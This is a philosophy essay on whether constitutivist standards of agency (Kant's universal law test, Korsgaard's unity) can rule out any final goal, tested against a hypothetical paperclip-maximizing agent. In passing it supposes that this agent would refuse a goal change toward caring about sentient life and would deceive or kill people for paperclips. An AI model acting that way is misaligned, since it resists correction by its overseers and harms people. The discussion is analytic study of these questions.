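# The emptiness objection: whether the formal aims of agency can rule out any final goal

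## What constitutivism claims and what the emptiness objection denies

Constitutivism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which some norms bind every agent because they follow from what it is to be an agent or to act. Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman have developed two well-known versions. The most ambitious constitutivists, including Korsgaard, try to derive the core of ordinary morality from the bare fact that someone acts. The emptiness objection is that this can't work, because the standards that come with agency are too thin to rule out any ultimate goal. Constitutivists have proposed that agents must act on principles everyone could adopt, or hold together as a unified self, or govern themselves, or make sense to themselves. Critics reply that an agent who cares only about paperclips could do all of that.

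Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, motivates the view with the example of Allen, who has several motives for murdering his uncle, including revenge and an inheritance. He has no motive against it, because he is a sociopath and doesn't expect to get caught. If reasons come from what a person wants, Allen has no reason to refrain, though most people think he has one. If reasons come from somewhere else, it is hard to see what they are or how they could move him. The constitutivist offers a reason based on an aim that is Allen's own but that he has simply because he acts, so he would have it whatever his character.

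### The chess analogy

Chess is the usual illustration. Katsafanas points out that someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but doesn't try to achieve checkmate is not playing chess. Players can also have other aims, such as prolonging the game or teaching an opponent a new move, which can conflict with this one, as long as they don't give it up altogether. Someone who plays to lose looks like a counterexample, but Katsafanas replies that she is playing a variant or a more complex version of chess, in which a further aim overrides the usual one. He adds that describing her simply as playing chess leaves out something important.

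On his definition, an activity constitutively aims at a goal when every instance of the activity aims at that goal, and aiming at it is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. He also adds a modest principle, which he calls Success, that an aim sets a standard of success and the standard gives reasons. For example, a chess player has a reason to move a rook if the move would bring checkmate nearer. The constitutivist hopes to repeat both steps for action in general. If all actions have the same constitutive aim, then everyone has the reasons that follow from it, whatever else they want. Kantian constitutivists prefer to speak of principles that an agent must be committed to in order to act at all. In both versions, a "constitutive standard" is one that applies to something because of the kind of thing it is.

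The chess analogy makes the strategy look easier than it is, for reasons Luca Ferrero sets out in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). A description of what chess is already includes its rules, but a description of what acting is doesn't include "do not murder", so the constitutivist has to derive that norm. The content question is which norms, if any, follow from the nature of agency.

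Constitutivism also faces an authority question about why an agent should care about the norms that follow from the nature of agency. Ferrero gives two examples. A person who declines to play chess isn't bound by its rules. The nature of a knife determines what makes a knife good, but there may be strong reason to destroy a perfect one if somebody could use it to kill. David Enoch presses the authority question with his "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the feature from which constitutivists derive norms.

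The emptiness objection concerns the content question. Someone who raises it can grant that agents must care about the standards of agency and deny only that those standards have enough content to rule out final goals. The two questions interact, and the philosopher Evan Tiffany presents constitutivists with a dilemma. A minimal conception of agency (thin agency) is hard to opt out of but may yield very little content, while a richer one (thick agency) may yield more but be easier to opt out of.

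### What it would take to rule out a goal

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. A formal standard concerns how an agent's goals, reasons and acts fit together, without specifying any particular goal. For example, "do not hold plans that defeat one another" is a formal standard, but "care about human beings" is not.

"Ruling out" a final goal can mean three things. A goal is *excluded as impossible* if nothing that had it could be an agent. Similarly, a man who moves chess pieces around to make a pleasing pattern, with no interest in checkmate, is not playing chess at all, so he doesn't count as a bad player. A goal is *excluded as defective* if an agent can have it but, by having it, falls short of a standard that binds her. A woman who wants checkmate, but wants even more never to lose her queen, does play chess, but her priorities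 will sometimes make her play it badly. A goal is merely *limited in pursuit* if it is allowed but some ways of pursuing it are not. The rules of chess allow someone to play for prize money, but she can't win it by moving a rook diagonally.

Critics who press the emptiness objection deny that formal standards can rule out any final goal as impossible or defective. They can accept that these standards limit how an agent may pursue its goal. Some constitutivists might settle for such limits, since an agent that may collect paperclips for their own sake but may not lie or kill to get them would be at most a nuisance. So it matters whether an argument against a final goal, if it worked, would show that the goal is impossible, that it is defective, or only that an agent may not pursue it in certain ways.

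(One qualification. A goal can be incoherent, like the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd at once. Nobody can bring that about, and a critic can concede it without embarrassment, since the goals in dispute are ones that an agent could at least in principle achieve.)

### The maximizer

The single test case is the maximizer, an agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Its features are fixed in advance so that nobody can defend a standard by quietly assuming that the agent is stupid. Its beliefs are accurate. It plans over long periods and will give up paperclips now for more later. It has a model of itself, so it knows its final goal and can predict what it would do if that goal changed. It can also give reasons for what it does, ask others for theirs, and understand the answers.

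The example is familiar from writing on artificial intelligence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses a version of it to explain the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, and implies nothing about which are likely or which are as they ought to be.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and he allows that an agent with all of these skills might not be fully rational. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. So the thesis conflicts with constitutivism if the constitutivist claims that the maximizer is impossible (assuming she and Bostrom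 mean the same thing by "agent"), but not if she claims only that it is defective.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues that an agent with such a goal need not be dim in any other way. If aliens paid human beings a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to harvest food. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same planning problem. Self-knowledge need not change its goal either. If offered a change that would make it care about sentient life instead, it would foresee fewer paperclips and refuse. An older and longer version of the article, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, says that the mathematical specifications of self-reflecting agents that researchers had produced by 2017 all left the choice of goal open. That is weaker evidence than it may sound, because a theorist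 who writes such a specification normally treats the goal as an input from the start, and a Kantian would object to doing so.

Bostrom's example of a paperclip maximizer does not include the ability to give and ask for reasons. The emptiness objection requires a maximizer with this ability, because otherwise a constitutivist could reply that a very efficient paperclip machine is not an agent in her sense.

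### A quick argument, and why it fails

There is a quick argument for emptiness, which goes like this:

1. Every agent has the constitutive aim, whatever her final goal.
2. For any final goal, there could be an agent who has it.
3. So, for any final goal, there could be an agent who has both that goal and the constitutive aim.
4. So the constitutive aim rules out no final goal.

Premise 2 is more or less the orthogonality thesis, and a constitutivist who thinks the maximizer impossible will deny it. Even if she grants it, the argument fails between steps 3 and 4, because an agent can have an aim without fulfilling it. Both players in a game of chess aim at checkmate, and at most one of them achieves it. Step 3 establishes that an agent can have both the final goal and the constitutive aim, but not that she can fulfil the aim while she keeps the goal. If she can't, the goal is excluded as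 defective. The woman who can't bear to lose her queen aims at checkmate like every other player, but her desire to keep the queen hinders her.

Constitutivists need this distinction in any case. Peter Railton and others have objected that if every action has some feature, and that feature is also the standard of success for action, then every action succeeds and nobody ever acts badly. Katsafanas replies that aiming at the standard makes something an action, and achieving it makes the action good. Ferrero describes a similar reply in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, that a bad action counts as an action because the standard applies to it, even if it doesn't meet the standard.

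Part of the quick argument survives, though. If anyone who acts at all thereby meets the standard well enough, then no agent falls short, and the constitutivist can't make use of the difference between having the aim and fulfilling it. Katsafanas thinks this is a severe problem. A person can aim to know about quantum physics and be satisfied with a popular account of it, and an agent might likewise aim to understand herself and be satisfied with understanding a little. The maximizer surely has a little self-understanding, and a little unity too. To exclude its goal, a constitutivist therefore has to show that agents are committed to meeting her standard to a high degree and that an agent with this goal can't do so.

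Whether the critic can show that the maximizer could fulfill a constitutive standard depends on the standard. The universality of constitutive aims isn't enough to show it, so she has to take the proposed standards one at a time, work out what fulfilling each would involve, and check whether the maximizer could do it.

### Relabelling

For one large class of standards there is a general argument after all, and it also gives a sharper meaning to the word "formal". It starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then it is possible to assign numbers (utilities) to outcomes so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the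 objects of preference in this theorem are lotteries, which yield prizes with given probabilities and can have further lotteries as prizes. The four axioms, which LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists, come to this in words:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
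- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good, to her, as B.
- Independence: she prefers A to B just when she prefers a mixture of A with some third lottery to the same mixture with B in A's place.

Suppose a rescue planner cares only about how many lives she saves and ranks lotteries by the expected number. The possible outcomes are 0, 10 and 100 lives saved. Every lottery has an expected number, so she can compare any two, and her preferences can't form a cycle. She ranks saving ten lives between saving a hundred and saving none, and she values a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred, and otherwise nobody, exactly as much as saving ten for certain, as continuity requires. She prefers an even chance of saving a hundred or nobody (expected number 50) to saving ten for certain. Mixing each option half and half with saving nobody lowers the expected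 numbers to 25 and 5, but she still prefers the first, as independence requires.

If we replace "lives saved" with "paperclips" throughout, the new agent ranks a hundred paperclips above ten and ten above none. It values a one-in-ten chance of a hundred paperclips exactly as much as a certain ten. It prefers an even chance of a hundred to a certain ten, and still does when we mix each option with an even chance of nothing. The arithmetic is unchanged, so all four axioms still hold.

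The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Let *f* be any rule that swaps outcomes one for one, so that two different outcomes never turn into the same one. Apply *f* to a lottery by giving each new outcome the probability of the old outcome it replaces, and let the new agent prefer *f*(A) to *f*(B) exactly when the old agent preferred A to B. It makes no difference whether one mixes first or relabels first:

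*f*(*p*A + (1 − *p*)B) = *p* *f*(A) + (1 − *p*) *f*(B)

The axioms involve only preference, indifference, probability and mixture, and *f* preserves all four. So the new preferences satisfy each axiom if and only if the old ones do.

The argument still holds if the maximizer's world contains people as well as paperclips and the maximizer is indifferent to the people. We can describe each outcome by a pair of numbers, lives first and paperclips second, and let *f* reverse the pair. The planner is indifferent to how many paperclips there are, so her relabelled counterpart is indifferent to how many people live.

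The axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern, but this use of them against constitutivism does not. A standard that relabelling leaves unchanged may rule out a pattern of preference, such as a circular one, but only regardless of what the preferences are about. It can't exclude the maximizer's goal and allow the planner's. Decision theorists needn't take this as a criticism. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, describe their subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. The argument also doesn't depend on the axioms being correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who receives $10,000 for each imperceptible increase in an electric shock, and who may reasonably want each increase even though he ends up in agony. If someone gives up transitivity because of such cases, relabelling still leaves the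 remaining axioms unchanged.

Means-end coherence also leaves the agent's final goal open. The instrumental principle tells agents to take the known and available necessary means to their ends, and on the least ambitious form of constitutivism that Katsafanas considers, it is the only norm that acting commits an agent to. Some philosophers prefer a version on which an agent who has an end must either take the means or give up the end. In both versions, the agent supplies the end. A maximizer that wants paperclips and won't obtain wire is incoherent, and so is a doctor who wants to cure a patient and won't fetch the only drug that works. Under the more permissive version, the maximizer could also become coherent by losing interest in paperclips, but nothing in the principle favours that over obtaining the wire. Sharon Street, whose view Katsafanas counts as a form of constitutivism, thinks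 that coherence among one's values is the only standard to which anyone is committed just by valuing things, so the emptiness objection has no force against her.

Relabelling leaves a standard unchanged only if the standard doesn't mention the things that get new labels, and a constitutivist has a special justification for mentioning agency. Suppose the standard is that no agent may prefer an outcome in which it has ceased to be an agent. Suppose also that one agent's final goal is its own continued agency, another's is paperclips, and each can either carry on or be melted down to make a thousand extra paperclips. The first carries on, while the second chooses to be melted down unless it could make more paperclips by carrying on. Their preferences are equally coherent, and relabelling turns one set into the other, yet only the first agent satisfies the standard. A critic may object that such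 a standard isn't really formal. But agency was the constitutivist's subject from the beginning, so she didn't have to bring it in from outside, as she would a concern for human life.

A standard that mentions agency might still fail to exclude the maximizer. Bostrom argues that agents with a wide range of final goals have an instrumental reason to stay in existence, because they can then keep promoting those goals. In almost all ordinary circumstances, the maximizer would protect its own agency as carefully as anyone does. To exclude its goal, a constitutivist needs a standard that an agent can't meet by protecting its agency merely as a means to that goal.

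## Hegel's charge that Kant's universal law test is empty

The oldest candidate for such a standard is universality. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that a rational agent must act on principles that could hold for everyone. A reviewer complained the next year that this requirement was empty, and G. W. F. Hegel later made the complaint famous. The same objection applies to constitutivists who hope to show that anyone who acts is committed to Kant's principle or something close to it.

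### Kant's formula and its two tests

Kant calls the principle on which a person acts her maxim. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, holds that a maxim must mention the agent's purpose as well as her act, because Kant's test is meant to determine whether her reason for acting is good enough. So a maxim has the form "I will do A in order to achieve P". The Formula of Universal Law requires her to act only on a maxim that she can at the same time will as a universal law. She must be able to will both that she acts on the maxim and that everyone does, together.

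Kant describes two ways a maxim can fail the universal law test. In a *contradiction in conception*, nobody can conceive of the maxim as a universal law. His example is a man who needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, Kant says, people would laugh at such promises, and nobody could get money by making one. In a *contradiction in the will*, the universal law is conceivable but the agent can't will it. A well-off man who resolves never to help anybody can conceive of a world where nobody helps anybody, but Kant thinks he can't will such a world, because he may need help himself one day. Kant connects the first kind of contradiction with strict duties and the second with wider duties, which leave the agent some choice about what to do and how much.

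The force of Kant's test depends largely on what "can't will" means. John Stuart Mill thought Kant had shown only that nobody would like the consequences if everyone acted on an immoral maxim. Defining a rational being as one who opposes bad consequences would turn that into a contradiction, but Korsgaard points out that the argument would then be circular. Kant wants to derive morality from rational willing, so he can't describe rational willing in a way that already includes morality. A constitutivist faces the same restriction. If she builds decency into her account of what an agent is, she hasn't shown that the maximizer fails to meet any commitment it already had.

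### From Pistorius to the *Philosophy of Right*

The reviewer was Hermann Andreas Pistorius. According to *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* (2021), his 1786 review charged that the categorical imperative needs a prior conception of the good. The categorical imperative is Kant's supreme principle of morality, and the Formula of Universal Law was his first attempt to state it. In his direct answer, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant insisted that the right comes before the good, which restates the position Pistorius had attacked. The maximizer already has a conception of the good, in which only paperclips are good. If Pistorius is right, the bare formula gives it no reason to look for another.

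The same *Critique* contains the example that Hegel attacked. A man holds a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it. His maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means, and keeping the deposit is perfectly safe. Kant's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose it were a universal law that people keep any deposit that nobody can prove.
2. Then nobody would leave a deposit without proof.
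3. So the law would abolish the practice on which the holder's plan depends.
4. So he can't will his maxim as a universal law.

Hegel objected to the step from 3 to 4 in an 1802–03 essay on natural law. He grants that deposits would disappear, but argues that a world without them would contradict only a world that has them, not itself. According to H. B. Acton's account of the essay, which Korsgaard quotes, Hegel thinks that Kant has assumed a system of property, and that the interesting question is why there should be one.

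The *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) generalises the point. If reason can only check whether a proposed law contradicts itself, Hegel says, then "one content is just as acceptable to it as its opposite". His example is property and its absence. Ganzinger (2024), in *Moral Law, Conscience and Reconciliation*, notes that Hegel does allow a contradiction in the absence of property once human needs are considered. People need a lasting supply of things, and they can't rely on one if anybody may take anything. But that contradiction depends on the need for a lasting supply, which has to be added to the test.

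Hegel's best-known statement of the charge is in §135 of the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), which *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?* (Freyenhagen 2011) quotes at length. Hegel credits Kant with the insight that a free will determines itself, but denies that any particular duty follows from the mere absence of contradiction. The absence of property, he says, is in itself no more contradictory than the absence of some particular people or family, or of all human life. Someone who already assumes that property and human life should exist can show that theft and murder contradict this assumption, but Kant's formula doesn't supply the assumption. Hegel could expect every reader to assume that human life should exist, but the paperclip maximizer doesn't assume this, and would prefer a world without people if it contained more paperclips.

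### Three complaints

These texts contain at least three complaints, and they need different answers.

The first is that the test permits everything. If an agent only has to check that her maxim doesn't contradict itself, almost any maxim will pass. Hegel says in §135 that one could justify any wrong in this way.

Another complaint is that the test gives conflicting verdicts. In the *Phenomenology*, Hegel imagines that the man with the deposit stops regarding it as someone else's property. He can then keep it without inconsistency, so the same act fails the test under one description and passes under another. F. H. Bradley later described a good maxim that seems to fail. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, so "help the poor" apparently destroys itself just as "steal" does.

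The remaining complaint is that the test takes its content from existing institutions. Kant gets a definite answer about deposits because his society has deposits, and an agent in a society without them would have no such maxim to test. Tucker (2025), in *Freedom and the Formalization of Experience*, raises the same worry about where the maxims come from. On his account of Hegel, individuals learn their ideas of right and of respectful behaviour from history and upbringing, and test only what they have already learned.

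The first two complaints are inconsistent, since a test that permitted everything could not give conflicting verdicts. Hegel can consistently say instead that every act passes under some description, which is still a serious problem if agents may choose their descriptions. The complaint about institutions could hold even if the test gave firm verdicts. It matters to constitutivists because, on their view, norms that follow from agency should bind agents whatever institutions they have.

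### The practical contradiction

Korsgaard thinks the contradiction lies in what the holder wills, not in a world without deposits, where Hegel looked for it. The holder wills such a world, and he also wills to profit from a deposit in it. So the premise missing between steps 3 and 4 is that the holder wants there to be deposits, because he proposes to use one. It doesn't matter whether he or Kant thinks deposits are good.

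She distinguishes three readings of the first test. On the logical reading, universal adoption would make the proposed act inconceivable, since nobody can make a promise where promising no longer exists. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with some natural purpose, or with a harmony of human purposes. On the practical reading, which she defends, universal adoption would make the act useless for the agent's own purpose. A man who makes a false promise to get cash wills that end and relies on false promises to achieve it. By also willing his maxim as a universal law, he in effect wills a world in which false promises no longer work.

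Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. But the answer to Hegel is available on either reading, because on both the contradiction is between the agent's use of a practice and the disappearance of that practice. The practical reading has a further advantage for constitutivists, because on that reading the contradiction is that of willing an end while rejecting the necessary means, which a good planner like the maximizer already tries to avoid.

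It also answers Bradley's objection. Someone who helps the poor wants them to have relief, and a world without poverty serves that purpose better. An act may abolish the conditions for performing it, as long as this doesn't thwart the act's purpose.

So the complaint that the test permits everything is false, because the test rules out acts like the false promise, which work only because most people act differently. The reply to the complaint about institutions is less complete, because the test rules out exploiting an institution but not trying to end it. Suppose someone takes things to end the system of property. If everyone did the same, property would end sooner, so his maxim passes for the same reason that "help the poor" does. Hegel's question about why there should be property is still open.

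Some acts also don't rely on any institution. Killing still works however many people do it. Korsgaard tries to deal with this through the example of a job applicant who murders his more successful rival. If people generally got jobs this way, someone would murder him for the job in turn. People who want something usually want to be secure in having it, and universal violence removes that security. She admits that this doesn't cover someone who kills for revenge or out of hatred, because he wants an immediate result rather than a lasting possession. She says Kant's theory best fits people tempted to make an exception of themselves in pursuing ordinary purposes, and has more trouble with "a diseased purpose".

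An agent can also avoid ordinary incoherence and still fail the test. Most people keep their promises, so an agent who lies to get money takes an effective means to her end, and the Kantian must explain why she should care what would happen if everyone did it. Korsgaard sketches an answer by comparing reasons with causes. If one event is sufficient to cause another, the connection must hold universally, and likewise, if a purpose is a sufficient reason for an act, it must be one for everybody. (She later developed a theory of action to support claims of this kind.) But causes have background conditions. A lit match ignites paper where there is oxygen, and this is true even if lighting every match at once would use up the oxygen. Similarly, the liar can accept that anyone who wants money has a reason to lie *where most people keep their promises*. That principle is as universal as the one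 about matches, and it doesn't imply that everyone could succeed by lying at once.

Even if Korsgaard can close this gap, her reading gives the first test little power over final goals. In discussing the duties of virtue, she says that the contradiction in conception test can't assign ends to anyone, though the contradiction in the will test can. Ganzinger reads Hegel as making much the same point. On his interpretation, Hegel doesn't deny that the first test can forbid some acts, but objects that it takes no account of the end a maxim contains and so can't determine which ends anyone should have. A Kantian needs the second test to answer this objection.

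### What a dependent being must will

The second test works only if there are purposes that an agent wills whatever her maxim is. Korsgaard suggests that two such purposes might be essential to any will, to be effective in pursuing its ends and to be free to adopt new ones. A world where nobody developed any talents or helped anyone else would frustrate both. She offers this only as a sketch and leaves open which purposes are essential.

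Other Kantians argue that duties only make sense for finite rational creatures, such as human beings, who have needs and can be tempted. A theory of duty may therefore use general facts about such creatures without importing any moral assumption. Freyenhagen sets out how Kant uses such facts to argue that everyone must have two ends. The first is one's own perfection, because human capacities need development and protection. The second is the happiness of others, because every human being naturally seeks his own happiness and can consistently will to do so only if he also accepts the happiness of others as a reason for action.

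Hegelians reply that ends as general as these settle very little. Freyenhagen points out that respect for another person required different things in twelfth-century Japan and in twenty-first-century Sweden, and that a duty to help people in need changes when a state begins to tax and redistribute. Kantians regard these as differences in how the general ends are applied. They add that without some general standard Hegel couldn't criticise a society that practised slavery.

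Constitutivists run into trouble earlier, because Kant's argument about happiness begins with an end that human beings happen to have, and the maximizer doesn't want to be happy. It does have needs, and is finite in that sense, since it can run out of steel or break down. The argument would have to start from those needs instead, and show that an agent who may need help with paperclips must take other agents' ends as reasons in their own right. Needing help does give the maximizer a reason to want a practice of mutual aid, and to do its share if it won't be helped otherwise, but it could do all of this for the sake of paperclips.

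### The appeal to humanity

Kant's Formula of Humanity may do better than the universal law test. It tells an agent to treat humanity, in herself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant means the capacity for rational and autonomous willing, so the formula could cover rational agents who aren't human. *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* argues that this formula and Kant's account of the highest good together answer Pistorius more fully than Kant's explicit reply does.

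Freyenhagen reconstructs the argument that humanity is an end for every rational being roughly as follows. Anything with absolute worth is an end for every rational being. Only a good will has absolute worth. The capacity for autonomy is part of what it is to have a good will. So this capacity, which is what Kant means by humanity, is an end for every rational being. If the argument is sound, an agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips lacks an end it ought to have, so its goal is ruled out as defective.

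The argument depends mainly on the premise about the good will. Hegel can grant this premise for the sake of argument, because he is trying to show that Kant fails on Kant's own terms, but the maximizer has no such reason to grant it. The argument also makes little use of universality. Anyone who relies on the Formula of Humanity in effect concedes that the Formula of Universal Law doesn't exclude final goals by itself, and needs a separate argument that agents must value the capacity for agency.

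### Tailored maxims and Freyenhagen's verdict

The complaint about conflicting verdicts is still unanswered, and Freyenhagen puts it as a dilemma. If an agent may test any maxim she likes, she can make any act pass by describing it suitably. If some descriptions are not allowed, the theory seems to contain substantive moral restrictions and is no longer formal.

In his example, a footballer he calls Eric Cantona kicks a fan for insulting him. Suppose the footballer's maxim mentions his nationality, his shirt number, the fan's name, the date and the stadium, and describes the fan as some matter at a certain place. Everyone can adopt this maxim without disrupting anything, because at most one person will ever be able to act on it.

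Kantians reply that before anyone tests a maxim, it must specify means that suit the agent's end and concern a type of action, and the agent must sincerely believe that it is the one she acts on. The sincerity condition matters most here. The footballer would still have kicked the fan if he had learned that he had the date wrong or that the fan was in another seat, so those details aren't part of his real maxim. Freyenhagen reports that Kantians regard such conditions as part of what it is to test one's own maxims, and therefore as compatible with the theory's formality.

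Hegel says in the *Philosophy of Right*, a few pages before his emptiness charge against Kant, that a murderer injures life itself, and not just an isolated piece of flesh. He criticises people who pick out one aspect of an act and call it the essence of what they did. On this view, the footballer who claims only to have kicked some matter has left out something that any thinking agent would know about his act. But a Kantian who borrows this idea needs an account of which aspects an agent may not leave out, and the universal law test doesn't provide one.

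Freyenhagen argues that the sincerity condition isn't enough, because a footballer who really did hold his peculiar maxim would pass the test, and it would still be wrong for him to kick the fan. The test can also reject innocent maxims. Under the segregation laws of the American South, Rosa Parks might have sincerely adopted the maxim of always sitting at the front of the bus, which fails the test because there aren't enough front seats for everyone. Korsgaard could reply that the test must include Parks's purpose, and that if she sits there to defeat segregation, universal adoption would serve her purpose well. But someone has to see that this is the relevant purpose. If Parks tests the more general maxim of resisting unjust practices by permissible means, she still has to know whether sitting at the front is one of those means.

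In response to such cases, Barbara Herman argues that people need "rules of moral salience". They learn these rules as they grow up and use them to recognize which features of a situation call for moral thought. She doubts that any method of assessing maxims could work for morally naive agents. Freyenhagen thinks this concedes a great deal, because people who can use the test correctly only after a good moral education can't use it as an independent check on the society that educated them. He concludes that the Hegelians narrowly win the argument. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports an overwhelming consensus that the formula fails as a procedure for deciding which acts are right.

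Herman's concession is a bigger problem for a constitutivist than for Kant. Kant could assume that his readers were human beings with an ordinary moral education, but the constitutivist wants norms that bind any agent, including the maximizer, which is as morally naive as an agent could be. The maximizer could memorise the rules of moral salience and use them to predict which features human beings care about, but this would give it no reason to mention those features in its own maxims.

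Some interpreters think this debate takes Hegel's charge out of context. Hegel wrote about formalism in logic and formalism in ethics side by side from his early years in Jena until the end of his career in Berlin, and they argue that his remarks on Kant belong to a larger dialectical argument. Freyenhagen deliberately sets this context aside because many Kantians treat the objection as self-standing and he wants to engage them on those terms. Ganzinger considers more of the context and concludes that Hegel's main target was moral subjectivism, the inability of a lone moral agent to determine objectively what she ought to do. Hegel's own solution involves relations between agents, an idea that some constitutivists have since taken up. These readings could change what we attribute to Hegel, but a critic of constitutivism can use the self-standing objection whether or not it was exactly his.

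### The maximizer's maxims

The maximizer's most general maxim is to do whatever will produce the most paperclips, so that there are as many as possible. If this were a universal law, everyone would work for paperclips, some by mining ore and others by growing food for the miners. Such a world is conceivable, and it would contain far more paperclips, so the maxim doesn't thwart its own purpose. The maximizer passes the test more easily than an ordinary selfish person would. Kant's deposit-holder wants to increase *his own* wealth, so other people who adopted his maxim would compete with him, whereas people who adopted the maximizer's maxim would help it make paperclips.

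Such a world might end with the last agent melting itself down for wire, after which nobody could follow the law. But as in Bradley's case, the maxim's purpose would have been fulfilled, so the maximizer can give the same answer Korsgaard gives on behalf of those who help the poor.

The second test depends on what the maximizer must will. If everyone were devoted to paperclips, the maximizer would be more effective and would have help whenever helping it produced more paperclips. The other purpose Korsgaard mentions is the freedom to adopt new ends. If every agent must value that freedom for its own sake, the maximizer can't will a world in which everyone is devoted to one thing, so the test would rule out its goal as defective. But the maximizer would then already be defective for having paperclips as its only final goal, whatever anyone else does. So the universal law adds nothing, and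 the argument depends on the claim that agents must value this freedom for its own sake, which Korsgaard's sketch doesn't defend.

The result is different when the maximizer considers how to get steel. Suppose its maxim is to promise payment that it doesn't intend to make, in order to obtain steel for paperclips. If everyone who wanted steel did this, the mills would demand cash in advance and the maximizer's promise would get it nothing. This is a contradiction in conception. (If the mill owners were devoted to paperclips as well, they would hand over the steel for nothing. But the maximizer is testing only its maxim about promises, so the mill owners keep their ordinary purposes.)

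The maximizer might narrow its maxim and make false promises only when nobody can detect them. That isn't enough, because Kant's deposit was already a case of this kind. If the mills knew that buyers broke every promise they could break without detection, they would stop accepting such promises. But suppose the maximizer lies only to sellers who wrongly believe they have a signed record of the debt. Even if everyone did this, and everyone knew it, sellers who thought they had a record would go on delivering steel. They would probably check their files more often, but some would still be mistaken, and the maxim would work on them.

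The sincerity condition doesn't help much here. The seat number didn't belong in the footballer's maxim, because he would have kicked the fan in any seat. But the maximizer wouldn't lie to a seller who had a record, since getting caught would leave it with fewer paperclips, so the missing record is part of its reason for lying. An agent that calculates well will have many sincere maxims with details like this, so the condition is weakest against the agents who are best at finding safe exceptions.

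The final goal passes both tests, unless someone adds a further claim about what agents must value, but some means of achieving it fail. Some constitutivists might have hoped to show at least that the maximizer could not lie or kill, and the tests don't quite establish that. The universal law test forbids the cruder lies. But Korsgaard's argument about the murderous job applicant relied on his wish to survive and be secure in his job, and the maximizer has no final interest in surviving or in owning the paperclips. If its maxim is to kill whoever stands in the way of more paperclips, it can accept a universal law that would sometimes require its own death. A Kantian could ask it to test a broader maxim, of killing whoever stands in the way of one's own final goal. Others might then kill it to make more stamps, which would mean fewer paperclips. But the maximizer kills for paperclips and would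 not kill if it learned that killing produced none, so by the sincerity condition the narrower maxim is the one to test.

The test gives the same results for the rescue planner, whose only final goal was to save as many lives as possible. She may pursue her goal, but she may not obtain medicine by making promises of a kind that nobody would believe if everyone who needed medicine made them. Her maxim also passes if she deceives only suppliers who have unknowingly lost their records.

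## Korsgaard's aim of unity

In her 1985 article, Korsgaard only sketched an answer to why an agent should care whether everyone could act on its maxim. She later argued that to act is to constitute oneself as a unified agent, which means, roughly, turning a collection of impulses into somebody who can do things, and that nobody can do this without acting on some law. If she is right, every agent, including the maximizer, is committed to unity just because it acts. The emptiness objection then depends on whether an agent whose final goal is making paperclips can be fully unified.

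### Acting as a whole

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), Korsgaard starts with a familiar picture in which reason and passion fight for control of a person. She calls this the combat model and thinks it makes little sense. If a person's actions are just the outcome of the fight, it is hard to say how they differ from her blushes and twitches. If instead she chooses whether to follow reason or passion, we need to know who she is apart from her reason and passions, and on what principle she chooses between them.

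Korsgaard prefers a constitutional model, which she finds in Plato's *Republic*. Plato compares the soul to a city whose classes have different jobs. In the soul, appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit (something like resolve) carries out the decision. Suppose a thirsty woman drinks a glass of water. On the combat model, she drinks because her thirst is stronger than anything that opposes it. On the constitutional model, she drinks because she has agreed to what her thirst proposed, even if nothing is wrong with the water and she feels no conflict.

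The comparison with a city helps explain when an act belongs to a whole and not just to a part. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if the attacker is a soldier acting on the orders of Sparta's rulers. In a civil war, the factions act without the city itself acting. Similarly, if one impulse among many moves a woman's body without going through her way of deciding, the movement is something that happened in her rather than something she did.

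In the philosophy of action, the problem of the disappearing agent is that if a desire and a belief cause an arm to go up, it isn't clear what role the person who raised it played. Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, says that any solution has to explain how the agent stands behind her action, as something over and above it, and how she actively brings it about. In Korsgaard's solution, the agent first unifies herself behind a principle. Unity comes in degrees, so a bad action can still be an action, just as a leaky house is still a house.

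### The argument against particularistic willing

Korsgaard connects unity with law by an argument in *Self-Constitution* (2009). Particularistic willing would be willing a maxim for one occasion only, without taking it to imply anything about any other occasion. She argues that nobody can do this. In a form close to Leffler's reconstruction, the argument goes like this:

1. To act, an agent must make herself the cause of something.
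2. She can do this only if she acts as a whole, as something over and above the impulses in her.
3. She acts as a whole only if she identifies with the principle on which she chooses between those impulses.
4. A principle that held for this occasion alone would be no different from the impulse she acts on.
5. So if she willed such a principle, there would be no difference between her and the impulse, and nobody would be acting.
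6. So to act, she must will a principle that also covers other occasions.
7. The categorical imperative is the requirement to will one's maxims as universal laws. So it binds anyone who acts.

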